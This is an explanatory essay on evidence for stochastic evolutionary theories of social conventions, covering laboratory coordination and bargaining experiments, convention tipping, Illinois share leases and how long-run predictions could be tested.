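| Game | Convention | Loss for those who prefer a | Their deviation rate | Loss for those who prefer b | Their deviation rate |
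|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All choose b | 43 | 15.8% | 67 | 9.4% |
| 2 | All choose a | 58 | 1.4% | 29 | 18.4% |
| 3 | All choose a | 58 | 6.5% | 20 | 34.8% |

In all three games, the group with less to lose deviated more. Lim and Neary interpret this as evidence that people deviate intentionally, towards the convention they prefer. But the people who would prefer a different convention also lose least by leaving the current one, so these figures are also consistent with people deviating more simply because they have less to lose.

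Mistake rates also depend on the setting. Frydman and Nunnari (2025), in *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, found that people coordinated more often when the experimenters drew the games' payoffs from a narrower range. They attribute nearly half the variability in behaviour to noise in how people process the payoffs. A mistake rate measured in one experiment may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in another, even when the participants are similar.

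### How do conventions form and tip?

Young describes an experiment by Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli in which 24 to 96 people had to agree on a name for a face. In each of 25 rounds, the experimenters showed randomly chosen pairs the same picture, and each person typed a name without knowing what the other would type. They earned a reward if the names matched and paid a small penalty otherwise. People knew only which names their own partners had used, and nothing about the network that determined whom they could meet.

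When people met only their four nearest neighbours on a ring, several names survived side by side. In a typical trial, five local conventions had formed by round 10, and people along the borders between them still failed to agree. When anyone could meet anyone, people failed to match more often at first, but one name was dominant by round 10 and had displaced all the others by round 24.

This experiment shows that a convention can emerge without anyone planning it or seeing the whole group. It doesn't test which convention wins, because every name paid the same. Some names may have come to mind more easily than others. That would help a group agree, but it would not explain why neighbouring parts of a ring settled on different names.

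Other experiments study how a convention ends, using a committed minority who always follow the alternative. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) report in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* that Centola and colleagues typically find a tipping point when the minority makes up 20 to 30 per cent of the population. They also cite experiments by James Andreoni and colleagues, who could predict the tipping point from measurable features of the population, and a 2025 study in which a committed minority tipped populations of AI language models.

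If two conventions are equally good and everyone sees the whole population, a committed minority must reach half the population before anyone else has reason to join it. People who see only small samples can switch much sooner. Suppose everyone outside the minority repeatedly samples a few people at random and does what most of them did. The committed share needed to convert everyone in a large population is as follows:

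| People in each sample | Committed share needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 9 | 22% |
| Everyone | 50% |

A few people happen to draw samples in which the minority's convention is the more common one. They switch, which makes such samples more likely for everyone else. So a tipping point of about a quarter is compatible with people choosing best replies to small samples.

The tipping point may also depend on how long the experiment lasts, since a minority that seems too small in a short experiment might succeed in a longer one. Shymanski and colleagues simulated a committed minority whose members move around a network, while everyone else follows the majority of their neighbours. In many versions, the minority converted the whole population if the simulation ran long enough. Greater mobility sped this up the most.

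In Young's model, however, people deviate from the convention by chance rather than out of commitment, and most return to it in the next round. Experiments with committed minorities show what happens once enough people have deviated, but the model's long-run prediction depends on how often that many people deviate by chance.

History provides examples of both persistence and sudden change. Young describes how American workers kept retiring at 65 until well into the 1990s, although a change in the law in the early 1960s had made retiring at any age from 62 equally worthwhile. Foot binding lasted for centuries in China and then almost disappeared within a generation. Young follows the political scientist Gerry Mackie, who credits reformers with ending it. They organised societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet.

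The end of foot binding fits the claim that conventions tip, but not the assumption that people deviate independently. A family that gave up the practice alone would have harmed its daughters' chances of marriage. The pledges reduced that risk because many families changed together.

### Does the predicted convention win?

Different assumptions about mistakes select different conventions in Lim and Neary's games, so we can use the games to compare them. The table shows what each assumption predicts for the long run and where play settled.

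| Game | Number who prefer a and b | Uniform mistakes | Logit choice | Intentional deviations | Where play settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 and 9 | All b | All b | All b | All b |
| 2 | 12 and 8 | All a | All a | All b | All a |
| 3 | 15 and 5 | All a | All b | All b | All a |

Only the assumption of uniform mistakes gives the right answer in all three games, which is odd because the students' deviations were clearly not uniform.

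The starting point could explain the match. Each game has a third convention, a split in which everyone chooses their own group's favourite, and all four sessions of Game 1 began close to it. In Game 2, it takes two people to tip the split towards a and five to tip it towards b. In Game 3, it takes one person to tip it towards a and seven to tip it towards b. In Game 1, three people can tip it either way, but on average slightly fewer people chose a in the first round than the split requires, so play began closer to b. So if the other games also began near the split, each population ended up at the convention that was easiest to reach from where it started.

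Play crossed from the range of one convention into that of another at least five times in every session, and 27 times in the most volatile one. But deviations became rarer over time, so the population had fewer opportunities to leave a convention in later rounds. Young's long-run prediction, by contrast, assumes a constant mistake rate.

Games in which one convention is safer and the other pays more have produced mixed evidence. Lim and Neary cite an experiment by John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil in which everyone's payoff depended on the lowest effort anyone made. Sufficiently large groups consistently ended up at the safer, lower-paying equilibrium, called the risk dominant one. Young's theory predicts this result, but Lim and Neary point out that all the standard alternatives do too.

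Frey, Corten and Buskens, in *Equilibrium selection in network coordination games*, found that experienced players coordinated on the payoff dominant equilibrium even though the other was risk dominant. Players' reactions to deviations also cast doubt on the idea that mistakes favour the risk dominant equilibrium. Inexperienced groups coordinated by adapting to one another, but the shape of the network did not affect how often they reached the payoff dominant equilibrium.

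Another experiment, *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures*, did find that the network mattered. People on a circle with overlapping neighbourhoods coordinated on the payoff dominant equilibrium less often than people in closed groups. That fits Ellison's argument that the risk dominant action can spread from neighbour to neighbour. The number of neighbours each person had on the circle made no difference in the long run.

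### Bargaining with a programmed seller

Gallo's bargaining experiment, which Young also describes, tests the more specific prediction that the side whose least informed members see fewer past deals should get less in the demand game. Groups of six students played the buyers for 50 rounds, and a computer program played the seller. They divided a pie of 17 units, a number chosen because it has no whole-number half or third.

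Before each demand, a buyer saw a random sample of the program's recent demands to that buyer's neighbours in a network, two for each neighbour. In the regular network, every buyer had four neighbours and saw eight demands. In the star network, the central buyer saw ten and the other five saw two each. The program sampled eight of the buyers' recent demands and chose a best reply 95 per cent of the time, and otherwise picked a demand at random.

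Gallo counted a group as having reached a norm if at least five of the six buyers demanded the same amount for four rounds in a row. On the regular network, 11 of 13 groups did so, after 33 rounds on average. Over the last ten rounds, buyers on the regular network demanded about 10 per cent more than buyers on the star network, as the theory predicts.

Buyers' shares differed far less between the networks than they would if each side's share were proportional to its smallest sample. That formula gives buyers 8.5 units on the regular network and 3.4 on the star, whereas the norms in the experiment gave them between 9 and 14. The formula holds only for large samples, so the experiment can test only the direction of the effect.

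Buyers may have done so well because the seller was a program and they knew how it chose its demands. Suppose the program has been asking for 8 units, and its sample of buyers' demands now contains seven demands for 9 and one for 10. Asking for 7 is certain to succeed, while asking for 8 succeeds seven times out of eight, so both earn 7 on average. A single high demand can therefore be enough to make the program lower its own. Buyers could take advantage of this, whereas a human seller might have resisted.

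The star network might also have lowered demands simply because buyers who had seen only two of the seller's demands asked for less out of caution. In Young's theory, small samples matter because they make an established norm easier to displace, but groups that took 33 of their 50 rounds to reach a norm had little time left to lose it.

### Farm leases in Illinois

Young and Mary Burke studied a convention outside the laboratory. Many Illinois landowners rented out their land for a fixed share of the harvest. A 1995 survey recorded the terms on several thousand farms and an index of how much each farm's soil could be expected to produce.

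If landlords and tenants negotiated every lease individually, tenants on better land would need a smaller share. A tenant who could earn 50 in another job would need half the harvest to stay on a farm that produces 100, two thirds on a farm that produces 75, and a quarter on a farm that produces 200.

Over 98 per cent of the Illinois share leases gave the landlord one half, two fifths or one third of the crop, and the tenant the rest. Equal shares were customary in the north of the state, while tenants in the south usually got three fifths or two thirds. In Tazewell County, in the north, almost every lease split the crop equally, although the best farms were nearly twice as productive as the worst. Farms with the same soil in different regions often had different terms.

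Young and Burke explain this pattern with a model in which landlords care about both their rent and whether their terms match those of neighbouring farms. Suppose a landlord whose farm produces 100 could gain 10 in rent by cutting the tenant's share from a half to two fifths. If all four neighbouring farms use half and half, and matching each of them is worth 4, the landlord would lose 16 by no longer matching them, which is more than the gain in rent. But if a whole district adopts new terms together, only farms along its edge stop matching some of their neighbours. The most likely long-run pattern therefore has uniform terms within each region, with different customs in regions where the average soil differs.

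The survey fits this model well, but could something else produce the same pattern?

- **Simple fractions.** People may like round shares whatever their neighbours do. But in that case, farms in the same county with very different soil should use different round shares.
- **A common cause.** Tenants in one area may all have similar opportunities in other jobs. This could explain why northern and southern tenants get different shares, but not why the shares cluster at a half, two fifths and a third.
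- **Sorting.** Better tenants may work on better land and earn their higher incomes through skill. If so, the best farms should produce even more than their soil predicts. Burke found no evidence of this. Tenants on good land earned more without being more productive.

These comparisons make it likely that local custom influences leases. They do not measure the strength of that influence, because the survey records terms at a single time. They also do not show that half and half is stochastically stable in Tazewell County, or how the custom arose there.

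### Telling influence from coincidence

The Illinois leases illustrate a general difficulty called the identification problem. Neighbours may behave alike because they influence one another, because they face the same conditions, or because similar people end up in the same place.

Young cites a study by Kaivan Munshi and Jacques Myaux, who followed contraceptive use in 70 villages in Bangladesh over eleven years and compared religious groups that shared a village but not a social circle. A woman was more likely to use contraception if more women of her own religion in the village did. Use among women of the other religion had no statistically significant effect. A new clinic open to everyone would probably affect both groups, so it cannot easily explain this result. But Young notes that women might have learned from friends that contraception was safe and useful, in which case the pattern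 would not show that they were following a norm.

Data on how many people adopt a behaviour over time are even harder to interpret. *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (Lorenzetti, Szekely and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which a convenient new norm can spread through single contacts if people care little about conforming. A burdensome norm in a conformist society needs support from several neighbours and spreads slowly at first. But shortcuts in the network can speed up or hold back adoption, so we may not be able to tell which process was at work from the total number of adopters over time.

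### What could test a long-run prediction?

Suppose the theory implies that a village will hunt hare 90 per cent of the time. Finding a village that hunts stag would be weak evidence against the theory, because this should happen one time in ten even if the theory is right. Watching the same village for fifty years would add little if conventions usually last for centuries, since nearly all the observations would come from a period under one convention. Stochastic stability is harder still to test on a single village, because it doesn't predict how much of the time the village will follow each convention at a particular mistake rate.

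Many villages would be much more informative. If ten villages with the same payoffs had developed independently, the chance that all ten hunted stag would be one in ten billion under the 90 per cent prediction. But real communities trade, migrate and copy one another, so their conventions are not independent. For example, ten former colonies that drive on the same side of the road as the country that ruled them are closer to one observation than to ten.

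Researchers can also count switches between conventions, which does not require waiting for the long run. Suppose they have records covering 4,000 village-years under each convention, and find 40 switches from stag to hare and 8 from hare to stag. The annual rates are 1 per cent and 0.2 per cent. If these rates stay the same, villages will hunt stag for 0.2/1.2, or one sixth, of the time in the long run. This would be evidence against a theory that predicted mostly stag hunting, even if most of the villages hunted stag when the records began.

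To test Young's theory, researchers have to measure payoffs separately from the choices people make. If they infer that hare must be the safer choice because people hunt hare, the prediction cannot fail. Experimenters can set the payoffs themselves, start some groups in each convention, and compare how often groups leave each one. They can also measure how deviations depend on payoffs and use that to calculate the long-run outcome, as Hwang, Lim, Neary and Newton did for contracts.

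For farm leases, Young suggests using records of when each contract came up for renegotiation. Researchers could then estimate how much more likely a landlord and tenant are to choose a half-and-half split when more neighboring farms already use it. They would still have to account for changes that affect all the farms, such as a rise in local wages.
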